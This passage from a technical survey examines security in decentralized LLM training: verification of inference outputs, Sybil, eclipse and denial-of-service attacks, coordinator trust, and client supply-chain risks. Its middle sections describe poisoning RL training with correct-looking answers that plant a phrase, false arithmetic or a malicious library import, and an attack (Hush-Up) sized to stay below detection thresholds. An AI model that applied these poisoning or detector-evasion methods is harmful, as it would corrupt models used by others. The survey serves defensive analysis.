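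Smaller changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues warn that 8-bit calculations look similar to 16-bit ones, and that small edits to a prompt or slight changes to the weights may go unnoticed. Reinforcement learning changes the weights very little from one step to the next, so TOPLOC might also miss a worker that keeps using an old checkpoint. This would do little harm if the checkpoint was only a few steps old, since a delay of four steps did not slow learning in a small test before INTELLECT-2. Ong and colleagues also warn that someone could make honest workers fail the check by finding prompts that cause unusually large rounding errors.

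Ong and colleagues calculated that zkLLM, which produces zero-knowledge proofs, needs 986 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion parameters. An answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days. By comparison, TOPLOC adds 0.26 milliseconds per token. Proofs have since become much faster. The newest system in Xia and colleagues' list runs at 53 tokens per second, and at that speed the same answer would take about 38 seconds.

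Even a valid proof can mislead someone who doesn't know the model's weights. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes a provider that advertises a large model but sets its weights so that it gives the same answers as a small one. The provider serves customers with the small model and runs the large one only when asked for a proof. The attack would not work in a run like INTELLECT-2, where the organizers know which weights the workers should use.

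### Text that the model did not write

TOPLOC checks whether the activations fit the text, but not which model wrote it. A worker can generate the answer with a small model, then run the finished text through the large model once to get valid fingerprints. This saves money because the large model, as in validation, processes the whole text in one pass instead of generating it token by token.

INTELLECT-2 therefore had several further checks:

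| Check | Cheating it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| The problems match those that the seed selects | Choosing easy problems or reusing old answers |
| The answer reaches the maximum length or ends with an end-of-text token whose probability is above 0.1 | Stopping early to save computation |
| The tokens' probabilities follow the usual pattern | Writing with a smaller model |
| Rewards and other reported numbers are within set limits | Reporting absurd values |
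| The file has the right format | Crashing the training software |

The probability check works because a model usually generates tokens to which it assigns a high probability, so most probabilities are close to 1. A smaller model sometimes generates tokens to which the large model assigns a very low probability, which creates a second cluster near 0. *VeriLLM* (2025) proposes a more direct test, in which validators compute the tokens the large model would have chosen and compare them with the submitted ones.

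The end-of-text check can also flag honest workers. If the model gives the end token a probability of 5%, an honest worker will pick it one time in 20. None of these checks prevents a worker from generating many answers with the right model and choosing which one to submit.

### Replaying the random choices

Validators can remove this freedom if they also fix the random numbers that the model uses to choose tokens. Many systems give every possible token a score, add a random number to each and pick the highest total. Suppose that "cat" has a score of 2.0 and "dog" 1.5, and the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the model writes "dog". A validator using the same seed gets the same random numbers, so it should also get "dog". If the worker submits "cat", that token's total is 0.3 below the highest. A small gap like this can come from rounding, but many gaps or very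 large ones suggest cheating.

Karvonen and colleagues call this method Token-DiFR. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest machines. By averaging the gaps, they could detect almost perfectly within 300 tokens whether a worker had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits. Milder compression of only the model's stored attention data took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method worked less well when they allowed for several kinds of GPU, and with one of the three models it missed a slight increase in the randomness of token choices.

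Karvonen and colleagues also developed Activation-DiFR, which compresses the activations with random projections instead of selecting the largest ones. It detected 4-bit compression from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC. Like TOPLOC, it cannot show that the model wrote the text, so they recommend using both of their methods when the stakes are high.

Prime Intellect reached a similar solution. Its *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) acknowledges that the first version of TOPLOC could not detect arbitrary text and announces a second version with reproducible random numbers. The company used the second version in a run launched in June 2025, in which 1,253 GPUs generated four million answers for a public dataset. It reports 37 penalties and a false positive rate of 0.000925%, which is 37 divided by four million, so it seems to count every penalty as a mistake. The figure suggests that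 honest participants faced little risk of being penalized, but it does not measure how many cheaters went undetected.

### Correct answers that poison the model

An answer can be harmful even if its format and final result are correct. GRPO gives each answer a single advantage and applies it to every token, including those unrelated to the solution. If a correct answer contains a strange sentence, training makes that sentence more likely along with the rest.

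*Hail to the Thief* tested four attacks of this kind in November 2025. Four participants shared their answers, and each used all the answers to train its own copy of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. One participant was malicious and supplied a quarter of the answers.

| What the attacker added to its answers | Effect on the honest models |
|---|---|
| The phrase "All hail to the thief" at the start of the reasoning | Almost 100% of answers contained it within 40 steps |
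| The claim that 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 is 5 | About 90% success |
| A library under the attacker's control, imported into correct programs | More than 50% success |
| Unnecessarily long reasoning | Answers more than doubled in length |

The library attack may be the most dangerous in practice, because an attacker could leave the library harmless during training and add malicious code once people are using the model. The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters, although most took longer.

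Poisoned answers have the most influence when the honest answers are wrong. Suppose 3 of 12 answers are poisoned but correct. If the 9 honest answers are all wrong, each poisoned answer has an advantage of 1.73. If 6 of the 9 are correct, the advantage falls to 0.58, and if all 9 are correct, it is 0.

An attacker who answers a problem alone can keep the others wrong on purpose by submitting nonsense. If a fraction $p$ of the group is poisoned and the rest earns nothing, the poisoned answers' combined influence is

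$$p \times \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

This is highest, at 0.5, when half the answers are poisoned, but is still 0.4 when only a fifth are. In INTELLECT-2, workers reported advantages as well as rewards, so each worker presumably generated whole groups of answers. The fixed choice of problems would have made the arithmetic attack harder, because the attacker needs problems in which 2 + 2 naturally comes up.

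Keeping the correct answers secret does not stop the attacks. An attacker can have the model solve a problem several times and use the most common answer in place of the correct one, which worked about as well in the experiments.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls GRPO essentially robust to poisoned preference data because GRPO doesn't use data about which answers people prefer. That assessment assumes that a trusted operator generates all the answers itself.

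### Two ways to filter the answers

*Hail to the Thief* also tested two defenses. In the first, participants checked whether every token was among the 50 most likely under their own model. This stopped the inserted phrase and the malicious library. It did not stop the false arithmetic, because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". It also failed to stop long answers, which the attacker produced by running the model 80 times per problem and submitting the longest correct result.

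In the second defense, a separate model with 14 billion parameters checked each answer and set that answer's reward to zero if it found anything wrong or irrelevant. This also stopped the phrase and the library from spreading. The false arithmetic spread until about step 50, and then the honest models unlearned it. Long answers still got through, and the only suggested remedy was a length limit suited to the task.

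The judge accepted only 1.5% of the answers with false arithmetic and 3.8% of those with the phrase, but it also rejected a quarter of the good solutions. A judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 96% of the good solutions but also 37% of the answers with the phrase, perhaps because it mainly checked the mathematics. None of the attackers tried to manipulate the judge, for example by hiding instructions to it in an answer.

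Fixed random numbers could stop all four attacks, including the long answers, because the attacker could no longer choose among 80 attempts. *Hail to the Thief* suggests combining them with software that gives identical results on every machine, but leaves this for later work. If validators instead allow for rounding differences, they also have to check the largest single gaps, because averaging over thousands of tokens could hide an inserted five-word phrase. Even a perfect replay of the text would not reveal a false reward.

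### Attacks within the rounding tolerance

Checks that allow for rounding errors can miss small, deliberate changes. *The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much damage a worker can do without exceeding normal hardware differences. The paper's attack, Hush-Up, applies when several workers each run one part of a model, as in SYNTHETIC-2. The attacker adds a tiny, calculated change to the activations it passes on, which makes the model stop generating text almost immediately.

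Shi and colleagues split each of three models with 27 to 31 billion parameters into five stages and had the attacker run the first. The attacker changed that stage's activations by less than 0.9%, no more than the difference the researchers had measured between two types of GPU. The attack reduced the share of tasks the models solved from between 71% and 98%, depending on the model and the test, to at most 10%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

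The researchers then tried four detection methods, including TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR and Pluralis's SENTINEL. They made the test easier by giving each method the attacker's location and checking only whether it detected an error there.

| Model | Attacks that TOPLOC noticed | Attacks that Activation-DiFR noticed | Attackers that either identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 48% | 99% | 0% |
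| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The attacker usually escaped because its change grew as it passed through the later stages and became large enough to notice only in the work of honest machines. If the network punishes whoever seems responsible, an attacker could get honest participants expelled.

The fourth method, *TAO* (2025), sets a separate tolerance for each operation and narrows a dispute to a single operation, much as Verde does for training. It identified the attacker every time with Gemma but never with the other two models. Shi and colleagues suggest checking each worker's output against the input it actually received, which would make false accusations less likely. The attacker could still avoid detection by keeping its change within the tolerance.

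Another possible weakness of TOPLOC is that it checks only the largest activations. *TensorCommitments* (2026) therefore considers attackers who change a model's output without changing its largest activations.

Hush-Up would probably have been less of a threat to INTELLECT-2. Each worker ran the whole model, so validators knew who was responsible for a bad answer. The end-of-text check should also have caught the attack, because validators recompute the stopping probability themselves, without the attacker's change. If the model had been split across workers, validators could have used the same check to reject the answer, but not to identify the attacker.

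## Fake identities, isolated nodes and flooding attacks

Scoring and checking updates works only if honest participants can find each other and exchange messages. An attacker can disrupt this without submitting a false update.

### How participants find one another

In some runs, a central server keeps a list of participants. Hivemind, an open-source library for training over the internet, instead uses a distributed hash table (DHT), which works like an address book that the participants store jointly. Ryabinin and Gusev chose a DHT in *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (2020) because machines constantly join and leave, and no single participant could keep a full list up to date. Each machine, or node, stores the addresses of only a few others. In a network of a million nodes, a search takes about 20 requests.

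1. A new node picks a long random number as its identifier.
2. It contacts one or more initial peers, whose addresses the user has to enter. They introduce it to other nodes, which it sorts into lists of up to 20 neighbors, called buckets.
3. To publish a record, such as its own address, the node hashes the record's name and sends the record to the five nodes whose identifiers are closest to that hash. The distance between two numbers is their XOR, which has a 1 wherever their binary digits differ. For example, 1010 and 1000 differ only in the third digit, which gives 0010, a distance of 2.
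4. To find a record, a node asks the closest nodes it knows. They return the record or the addresses of nodes that are closer still.

Participants also use the DHT to form groups for averaging. In Hivemind, they look up a key made of the run's name and a few binary digits, and those with the same key form a group of, say, 16. They average within that group and then form new groups. If the groups mix well, 256 participants can reach the overall average in two rounds, because 16 × 16 = 256.

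An attacker can interfere at each stage:

| Stage | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Choosing an identifier | Join many times and place nodes next to a chosen record |
| Contacting initial peers | Run those peers and introduce newcomers only to accomplices |
| Searching | Withhold records or return only hostile neighbors |
| Forming a group | Fill the group with its own machines, or join and then go silent |
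| Downloading the current model | Offer old or altered weights |

An attacker can easily place nodes close to a record's hash because Hivemind lets users set their own identifiers. An attacker with five nodes closer to the hash than any honest node would receive every new copy of the record and could claim that it does not exist.

Gorbunov and colleagues require participants to sign their records so that a hostile node cannot alter them. The node could still save an old signed record and resend it later, so the signature also covers an expiration time, and nodes prefer the record that expires last. Signatures do not stop a node from withholding a record.

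An attacker can also disrupt averaging by going silent. By default, Hivemind's averaging module has no limit on how long it waits for the next piece of data, so one silent member could hold up its group unless the organizers set a limit.

### Why it is hard to limit identities

In a Sybil attack, one party joins under many identities. It can use them to outvote honest participants, collect rewards twice or gather every stage of a model split across participants. Douceur (2002) proved in *The Sybil Attack* that networks without a trusted authority can prevent these attacks only under conditions he considers unrealistic.

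Without an authority, a participant can tell two strangers apart only by setting them a task that one machine could not do twice, such as solving two puzzles within a time limit. Douceur identified four problems with this:

- An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest permitted participant can pass as ten participants.
- If the tests take place one after another, a single machine can pass any number of them.
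- If participants accept anyone for whom ten members vouch, ten attackers can vouch for as many fake identities as they like.
- If honest participants run their tests at different times, one weak attacker can show a different identity to each group of them. With 100 honest participants and ten vouchers required, it can obtain ten identities.

To avoid these problems, participants would need to have nearly equal resources, test all identities at the same moment, and accept an identity only if more participants vouch for it than there are attackers. Resources in training networks are far from equal. INTELLECT-2's workers, for example, ranged from consumer graphics cards to full servers of H100 chips.

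A training network can operate without a count of the people taking part. If a participant's influence depends on how much useful work it does, splitting that work among several identities gains it nothing. Douceur's proof does not rule out such a system.

### What a new identity costs

Networks can also make identities expensive.

| Price of an identity | Cost of 100 identities | Main weakness |
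|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | About eight minutes on one processor, at five seconds each | Too cheap to stop a determined attacker |
| Registration fee | 100 fees, which are not refunded | Also deters honest participants with little money |
| Stake | 100 deposits, returned if nobody detects cheating | Costs little if the attack goes unnoticed |
| Proven compute | The work of 100 honest participants | The attacker can rent machines |
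| Vetting | 100 convincing false identities | Needs a trusted authority and excludes anonymous participants |

Fees and stakes also make attackers pay again each time they return after a ban. Vetting can in principle prevent Sybil attacks altogether, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that the vetting authority must ensure that everyone gets only one identity, and that Douceur gives no method for doing so.

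A network can also give newcomers less influence until they have behaved well for some time. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) tested this in federated learning, where nodes voted on whether to accept a new model while an attacker created fake nodes. Equal voting failed once the fakes outnumbered the honest nodes. Weighting votes by reputation worked better than equal voting or requiring five-second puzzles, but the weights alone give limited protection. Newcomers started at 0.5 and proven honest nodes had more than 0.85, so about 17 fakes could match ten honest nodes at 0.85. The system therefore also restricts newcomers during a waiting period.

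### Probation for newcomers

A participant whom Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol bans for cheating could simply rejoin under another name. They therefore propose a probation period:

1. The newcomer computes gradients like everyone else, but the others leave them out of the average. It publishes a signed hash of each gradient in the DHT.
2. The protocol's usual random checks also cover these gradients.
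3. After $T$ successful checks, the newcomer becomes trusted and its gradients count.
4. A single missing or false hash leads to a ban, both during probation and afterwards.

Suppose an attacker with one GPU registers two identities, and each must pass $T = 10$ checks to become trusted. At each step, the attacker computes a gradient for one identity and invents a hash for the other. If it divides its time equally, each identity has a $0.5^{10}$ chance of passing, or about one in 1,000. The attacker would gain an average of 0.002 trusted identities, compared with one if it had registered only once. With 16 participants and one check per step, this probation would last about 160 steps on average.

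Gorbunov and colleagues want the probation period $T$ to be long enough for the model to recover from one attack before the attacker can return. In their experiments with almost half the participants malicious, a probation lasting a tenth of the training time would have been more than three times as long as the slowest recovery. But an attacker who works honestly through each probation can keep coming back.

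The method assumes that attackers control less than half of the compute. The actual limit is slightly lower, because malicious validators can approve each other without repeating the work and use the time saved to support more identities. Half of the compute may not cost much in a small run. In Covenant-72B, which did not use this method, about 17 servers contributed to each round. At Cruz's price, an attacker could rent 17 more servers for about $20,000 a day.

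To slow down such an attacker, the protocol allows at most half as many newcomers on probation as there are trusted participants. If there were 20 trusted participants, all honest, an attacker with enough machines could add 10 in the first probation period and 15 in the second, giving it 25 of the 45 trusted places. It could also keep honest newcomers waiting by occupying all the places on probation.

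The validators must be able to repeat each calculation exactly as prescribed, so the method would not suit Gauntlet, which lets participants change how they train. Gorbunov and colleagues call the method a heuristic because their proofs do not cover it. Their experiments used fixed groups of 16 or 64 machines, so they did not test how well the method keeps out fake newcomers.

### When all of a node's neighbors are hostile

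Probation also relies on messages reaching every honest participant. In an eclipse attack, the attacker takes over all of a node's connections and so controls the information it receives about the network. The node may have dozens of neighbors that send it matching data because they all belong to the attacker.

*Eclipse Attacks on Bitcoin's Peer-to-Peer Network* (Heilman, Kendler and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated on live Bitcoin nodes that an attacker can isolate a node from the rest of the network. A Bitcoin node chooses its connections from a stored list of addresses. An attacker with enough internet addresses can fill the list with its own and wait for the node to restart. The node then connects only to the attacker, who can hide transactions from it. For example, a merchant might accept a payment without seeing that the buyer has already spent the same coins elsewhere.

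In a Hivemind network, newcomers are the easiest targets because they know only their initial peers. Starting with several peers that have different owners reduces the risk. If three such peers each had an independent 10% chance of being hostile, the chance that all three were hostile would be 1 in 1,000.

Established nodes are harder to isolate. A full bucket either splits in two or rejects new contacts, so attackers cannot easily push out old ones. But they could flood the old contacts with traffic until those stop responding. Hivemind excludes an unresponsive node from searches for five seconds and doubles that period after each further failure, so ten failures in a row lead to an exclusion of about 43 minutes.

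In a training run, hostile neighbors could hold back recent updates so that the victim keeps training old weights. The early version of Gauntlet penalized outdated weights, so this attack could reduce an honest competitor's pay. The neighbors could instead discard the victim's own updates. For a server in Covenant-72B, that would waste about $17 of computing time every 20 minutes. They could also supply altered weights. The victim could detect this with a checksum, but only if the checksum came from a source that the attacker did not control, or if the organizers had signed it.

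An attacker who isolates a group of participants could split the run into two models. A short split might do little harm, because participants in DiLoCo already train separately for hundreds of steps. After a long split, the two models might be too different to average, and the organizers would have to discard one. If the groups were the same size, they would lose half of the work done since the split.

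A split can also give attackers a majority. Suppose a run has 16 honest participants and five attackers. If the attackers cut off four honest participants and take part in both groups, they make up five of the nine members of the smaller group. They could then outvote the honest members in any protocol that relies on an honest majority.

Nobody appears to have demonstrated an eclipse attack on a training network, but Hivemind networks have split by accident. In *Seeking advice on improvement reliability of communication*, samsja described problems using the library for Prime Intellect's OpenDiLoCo project. Four participants with the same initial peers fairly often formed two separate networks of two, even in tests on a single machine. Organizers might therefore mistake a deliberate split for an ordinary fault.

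### How INTELLECT-2 protected its servers

A denial-of-service attack overloads a machine or its internet connection so that others cannot use it. *INTELLECT-2* describes several defenses, the first of which was to hide addresses. A new worker sent its address to a discovery service and waited for an invitation from the orchestrator, the program that assigned the work. Only the orchestrator could see workers' addresses, and newcomers did not learn the orchestrator's address until it invited them. Each invitation carried a cryptographic signature, which the worker used to join through a public ledger. Cloudflare, a company that filters hostile traffic, protected the central services.

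The second defense protected SHARDCAST, the relay servers that broadcast the weights. The firewall admitted only active workers, and the relays limited how many requests each IP address could make. The organizers could also quickly block workers that misbehaved.

In *INTELLECT-2*, workers spread their downloads over the relays by choosing each relay with a probability proportional to its success rate multiplied by its speed. Suppose relay A can send 1,000 megabits per second and relay B 500, and 90% of requests to each succeed. The scores are 900 and 450, so workers choose A two-thirds of the time. If an attack reduces A's success rate to 10%, its score drops to 100 and workers choose it only 18% of the time. Because they still try A occasionally, they notice when it recovers.

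Rate limits rely on attackers having few internet addresses. Douceur warned that systems using addresses as identities depend on whoever allocates the addresses, and that a change in how they are assigned can weaken the systems' security. A firewall on a relay cannot help if an attacker sends enough traffic to fill the relay's internet connection.

Prime Intellect considered letting workers pass the weights directly to each other, which would have reduced its dependence on the relays. Workers could have checked each piece for tampering, but they would have seen each other's addresses and could have attacked one another. Prime Intellect kept the relays because it decided that direct sharing would add too much complexity and risk. *INTELLECT-2* reports no attack on the relays, so it is unclear how well their defenses would have worked.

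### IOTA's first launch

Macrocosmos came under attack when it launched IOTA publicly in June 2025. The company planned to train a model with 15 billion parameters in five stages, but the launch failed almost immediately. Cruz blames both overload and attacks, though he does not describe the attacks or say whether the system would have coped with the load without them. IOTA already relied on a central orchestrator in the design that Quinque and colleagues describe, so having one was not enough to keep the system running.

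In July, Macrocosmos switched to a smaller test model with 1.5 billion parameters and three stages. It ran more than 700 controlled experiments between August 2025 and April 2026 while rebuilding its software. It then trained Orion-100B only on machines it had rented. Macrocosmos plans to let untrusted participants join similar runs after it tests mixed hardware and machines that can drop out at short notice. A separate public network, Train at Home, already uses the same technology, but Cruz describes it as a demonstration that needs more work before it can train large models at an acceptable speed.

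### Cloud storage instead of direct connections

Templar's participants exchanged updates through cloud storage instead of connecting to each other directly. Lidin and colleagues explain that participants did not have to configure their firewalls for incoming connections, and that the storage service recorded when each update arrived. Participants also did not need to reveal their home IP addresses to each other. To isolate a participant, an attacker would have to interfere with their access to the blockchain or the storage service, because there were no neighboring nodes to take over.

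Because all communication passes through the cloud provider, an outage could stop every participant at once. The provider could also close the accounts. Several providers offer compatible storage, so participants could use different ones, and an outage at one would then exclude only some of the updates. Templar also depended on a single validator to announce the checkpoint and choose whose updates to use. Lidin and colleagues suggest decentralizing these tasks later.

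### Openness and resilience

INTELLECT-2, Templar-1B and Pluralis-8B all let strangers join and completed their training, but all three depended on central services or storage. These runs do not establish whether a large open run can survive without such support, and nobody has tested this by running the same training under attack with and without central services.

Prime Intellect acknowledges that its orchestrator and discovery service are possible single points of failure and plans to replace them with a DHT. This would remove an obvious target, but nodes in a DHT have to know each other's addresses, which Prime Intellect deliberately hid in INTELLECT-2. It would also have to deal with false identities and hostile neighbors in the DHT.

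If the organizers mainly want a finished model, central servers are probably the better choice. A flooding attack may interrupt training for hours, but the organizers can resume from the last checkpoint. Central servers are unsuitable for organizers who want a network nobody can shut down, because whoever controls the servers can stop the run.

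## Trust in the coordinator and the client software

Whoever runs the central parts of a training network can stop a run and decide who takes part, whose work counts and which copy of the model is official. People who later use the model have to trust these decisions without having seen them made. Participants also have to run the organizers' software on their own machines.

### Who decides what

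Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of centralization. A network is algorithmically centralized if a single server combines everyone's work. It is operationally centralized if an organization tells the machines what to do and monitors them, even when the machines exchange results directly. A run without a central server for updates can therefore still depend heavily on its organizers.

| Decision | Templar-1B | INTELLECT-2 | Pluralis-8B | Psyche |
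|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Anyone who registers | Prime Intellect's orchestrator sends invitations | Pluralis's Authorizer program admits machines | Nous Research approved machines at first |
| Model and data | Templar, though participants could add data | Prime Intellect | Pluralis | Nous Research, for the runs it has announced |
| Official checkpoint | The validator with the largest stake | Prime Intellect's training servers | Pluralis's machines | A program on the Solana blockchain, which receives a link from participants |
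| Whose work counts | The same validator | Prime Intellect's validators | Pluralis's machines average the workers' weights | Participants report whose updates arrived |

In Templar-1B, a single validator chose the checkpoint and the updates that everyone used, even though anyone could join without approval and several validators' scores could determine participants' pay.

Lidin and colleagues explain that participants could change their own software but had good reason to follow the validator's list of updates. Someone who left out an update they distrusted would end up with different weights and could lose pay. A dishonest validator could therefore have put an accomplice's poisoned updates into every copy of the model. An attacker with enough money could also have bought the validator role, since it went to whoever held the largest stake.

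INTELLECT-2's orchestrator assigned work and could also read workers' logs and restart their programs. Prime Intellect ran it in the same group of servers as the other central services. Workers also had to trust the company's validators, because they lost their stake if a validator rejected their file. *INTELLECT-2* acknowledges that the central services require a degree of trust that may not suit a permissionless network.

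Pluralis let only its own machines calculate averages because they had reliable connections. If a contributor had left halfway through averaging, everyone would have had to keep their old values for part of the weights. However, workers added whatever changes Pluralis's machines sent back, so an attacker who took over one of those machines could have altered part of every copy of a stage. The Authorizer also checked that newcomers were running the official software, according to Avraham and colleagues. This check should stop careless changes to the software, but people who control their own machines can try to fake its result.

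### Psyche's program on Solana

Psyche's coordinator is a program on Solana, a public blockchain. It keeps the list of participants and moves the run from one phase to the next. It also supplies the random numbers that determine which data each participant trains on and which participants act as witnesses. Witnesses report whose results arrived. Nous Research writes that the program coordinates runs with "no human intermediary".

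The coordinator program starts training once enough participants have joined. If too few remain or too few witnesses report, it stops early and has some participants save a checkpoint. Participants can therefore force a pause by leaving together or withholding their reports. The program also removes any participant that enough others report as unresponsive, so a group of attackers might be able to expel an honest one.

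People still decide what the program is used for. Nous chose to train its next Hermes model from ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B and selected the datasets to test for later models. Someone may also be able to replace the program. According to Lido, which offered a token-staking service on Solana, programs there have an upgrade authority, an address that can install a new version. Whoever controls that address can change the rules for joining, pausing or naming a checkpoint.

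Neither of Nous's two articles about Psyche identifies who holds this authority or who can pause a run by hand. Participants can look up the address on the blockchain, but they may not be able to tell from it who has the keys. Solana also lets developers give up the authority permanently, which would prevent anyone from changing the rules but also from fixing a security flaw. LambdaClass' *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* describes Psyche as a way to distribute control "away from a small number of centralized actors", but how far Psyche does so depends largely on who can upgrade the program.

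Networks can reduce the risk by requiring several people to approve an upgrade. Lido gave its administrator powers to a group of seven, four of whom had to agree. Suppose each person's key has a 5% chance of being stolen, independently of the others. If only one person holds a key, a thief succeeds 5% of the time. If two of three people have to sign, the chance falls to 0.7%, and with four of seven it falls to 0.02%. But shared control gives little protection if one person can get the others to sign, which is what Covenant AI alleged about Bittensor.

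### Covenant AI's break with Bittensor

Three people jointly controlled the account that upgraded Bittensor's network. On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. He claimed that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves had "effective control" over the three and changed the network whenever he liked. Dare and Steeves had both earlier helped write the first Gauntlet paper.

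The Block reported four more specific accusations. Steeves answered them the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

| Dare's accusation | Steeves's reply |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended the flow of new tokens to Covenant AI's subnets. | He has no power to do this. He sold some of his holdings in the subnets, which affected the flow as any sale would. |
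| He took away the team's ability to moderate its community channels. | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism. Dare remained a moderator. |
| He deprecated the subnets' infrastructure without consent. | He did not know what this referred to. |
| He put pressure on the company with large token sales during conflicts. | He sold less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams and has the right to trade. |

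Steeves confirmed that he had sold tokens and restricted Dare's ability to delete posts. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the three-person group. The two reports do not establish whether he controlled the group or whether he meant the sales as punishment.

Both men could be partly right about the flow of tokens. Steeves said that buying and selling a subnet's token changes how many new tokens the subnet receives. If so, a large investor could reduce a project's income by selling, without any special power over the network. Steeves said he sold because the subnets were not running and were destroying nearly all their tokens. Templar normally destroyed about 95% of participants' tokens, but its Crusades contest paid out the rest.

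The price of TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement. Someone holding 28 TAO, the most a Templar-1B participant could earn in a day, lost almost $1,500. Participants paid in a network's own token can therefore lose money over disputes in which they have no say.

Covenant AI said it would continue its work elsewhere. Steeves wrote that Covenant AI's old subnets would become the first on Bittensor to run "headless", meaning without an owner. He also proposed tying subnet ownership to how long a team locks up its tokens, so that investors would see if the owner was preparing to sell. It is unclear whether the old subnets ever worked without an owner, but Bittensor got a successor training project, Teutonic. The dispute did not affect access to Covenant-72B, because its weights were already public.

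### What the software can do to a participant's machine

Participants take a more direct risk when they install the client, the program that connects their machine to the run. Under the instructions in Pluralis Research's *Agora Client*, newcomers copy the code from GitHub, run a script and open a port to the internet. They also need a Hugging Face access token. An attacker who took over the code repository could run programs on every newcomer's machine and steal these tokens.

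INTELLECT-2's organizers could send participants new programs throughout the run. Each worker regularly requested a task from the orchestrator. The task specified a container (a program packaged with everything it needs), its settings and the command to start it, and the worker started the container with Docker. Direct access to Docker normally gives a program control of the whole machine, because the program can start a container that reads and changes any of the machine's files. Someone who took over the orchestrator could therefore have attacked hundreds of machines at once.

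Pluralis had less control over machines that had already joined. Its client checks for problems such as invalid gradients or repeated failures in averaging and shuts itself down if it finds one. Avraham and colleagues explain that this matters because the organizers have no privileged access to contributors' machines.

The model can also produce dangerous code. INTELLECT-2's workers filtered the model's programs and ran them in a sandbox. Prime Intellect considered this sufficient for simple exercises but not for tasks that need access to files. If an attacker had taught the model to import a malicious library, as in *Hail to the Thief*, the participants' machines could have been among the first to run it.

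Even opening a model file can be dangerous. PyTorch, the most widely used training library, traditionally saves models in Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include a command to run any program. PyTorch has a restricted loading mode meant to block such commands, but its developers disclosed in April 2025 that a specially prepared file could get around it in versions up to 2.5.1. The risk is greater in open runs because participants constantly download files from strangers. If they exchanged updates as pickle files, one participant could attack all the others and the validators.

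In July 2024, an attacker stole tokens worth about $8 million from Bittensor users. Opentensor later explained that someone had uploaded a malicious version of the Bittensor package to PyPI, the public index from which Python users install software. When users unlocked their wallets, the package sent their keys to the attacker. Opentensor stopped the theft by putting the blockchain into a safe mode that blocked transfers, which shows that one organization could halt the network at that time.

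### Checking a download: CrowdGPT

CrowdGPT, a project for training a small model on home PCs, avoids the pickle problem. Its *Crowd-v1* offers the starting weights as a plain list of numbers, which the client reads as values rather than commands. It also gives a SHA-256 checksum for each file, but stores the checksums in the same place as the files, so an attacker who could replace a file could probably replace its checksum too. INTELLECT-2 had a similar weakness because its relay servers distributed both the weights and the checksums.

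CrowdGPT's starting weights are random numbers generated from a published seed, 42, so anyone can check the download by running the public code and comparing the results. This check no longer works once training begins, because nobody can recreate trained weights from the seed alone.

Such a test is useful because the model's description is inconsistent. The listed design has 657,787,392 parameters, which take up 1.3 GB at 16 bits each, but the description also gives a file size of about 1.0 GB and a count of 502 million parameters. The smaller figures may come from an earlier version. Without a reliable checksum, a participant who downloaded a file of unexpected size could not tell whether the description was outdated or someone had tampered with the file.

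### How participants can protect themselves

Signed releases let participants check that software comes from the holder of a particular key. Signing could have prevented the Bittensor theft if users' computers had required a signature the attacker could not produce. It does not help if the attacker steals the key or the organizers are dishonest.

Reproducible builds make it harder for organizers to hide code in the software, because anyone can build the program from the published source code and check that it matches the official download exactly. Someone still has to read the source code and the changes in every update. In INTELLECT-2, checking the worker software alone would not have been enough, because the orchestrator could send it new containers at any time. The worker would also have had to refuse containers that did not match a published, signed list.

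The easiest way to prevent model files from running malicious code is to use a safer format. Safetensors, for example, stores only numbers and their labels, so loading a model does not run code from the file, although the weights can still contain a backdoor.

Sandboxes limit the damage when the other measures fail. A participant can run the client in a virtual machine with no personal files, or on a separate computer. Bittensor also has separate keys for everyday work and for holding money, so participants can keep the key that holds money off the training machine. But a sandbox cannot block all internet access, because the client has to exchange updates. A malicious client could still use the connection to attack other people.

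### What a public record proves

Organizers can make their decisions easier to check by publishing a log in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one. If they later change an entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite every later entry, and anyone with an old copy of the log could still notice. A blockchain makes undetected changes even harder because many machines keep copies.

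Such a record can prove that the holder of a key submitted a statement before a certain time and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true. For example, Gauntlet's validators posted their scores on Bittensor's blockchain, but a validator who copied someone else's scores left the same kind of record as one who had tested the updates. INTELLECT-2's ledger recorded who owned the run and what each worker had contributed, but it could not show whether the rewards in a worker's file were correct.

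Psyche's witnesses submit a compressed record of the results they received, called a Bloom filter. It starts as a row of zeros. For each result, several hash functions pick positions in the row, and the witness changes these to 1. If any of a result's positions is still 0, the witness did not record that result. If all are 1, the witness probably did, but other results may have filled the same positions by chance. With three positions per result and half the row filled, this would happen for one missing result in eight. A longer row would make such errors rarer.

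Even a perfect record of this kind would show that a result arrived, but not that the participant calculated it honestly. Nous Research plans to have participants repeat some of each other's work and compare the results, but it called a practical way to do this "still an open problem".

Public updates allow a stronger check of the official checkpoint. Anyone with an earlier checkpoint can rebuild the new one from the updates on the validator's list, without a GPU, and compare the weights. Several validators could do this independently, and participants could accept only a checkpoint that most of them confirmed. This would expose a validator who secretly altered the weights, but not one who favored an accomplice's updates. The validators would also have to rebuild the checkpoint themselves, since they could confirm another validator's result without checking it, just as they could copy its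 scores.

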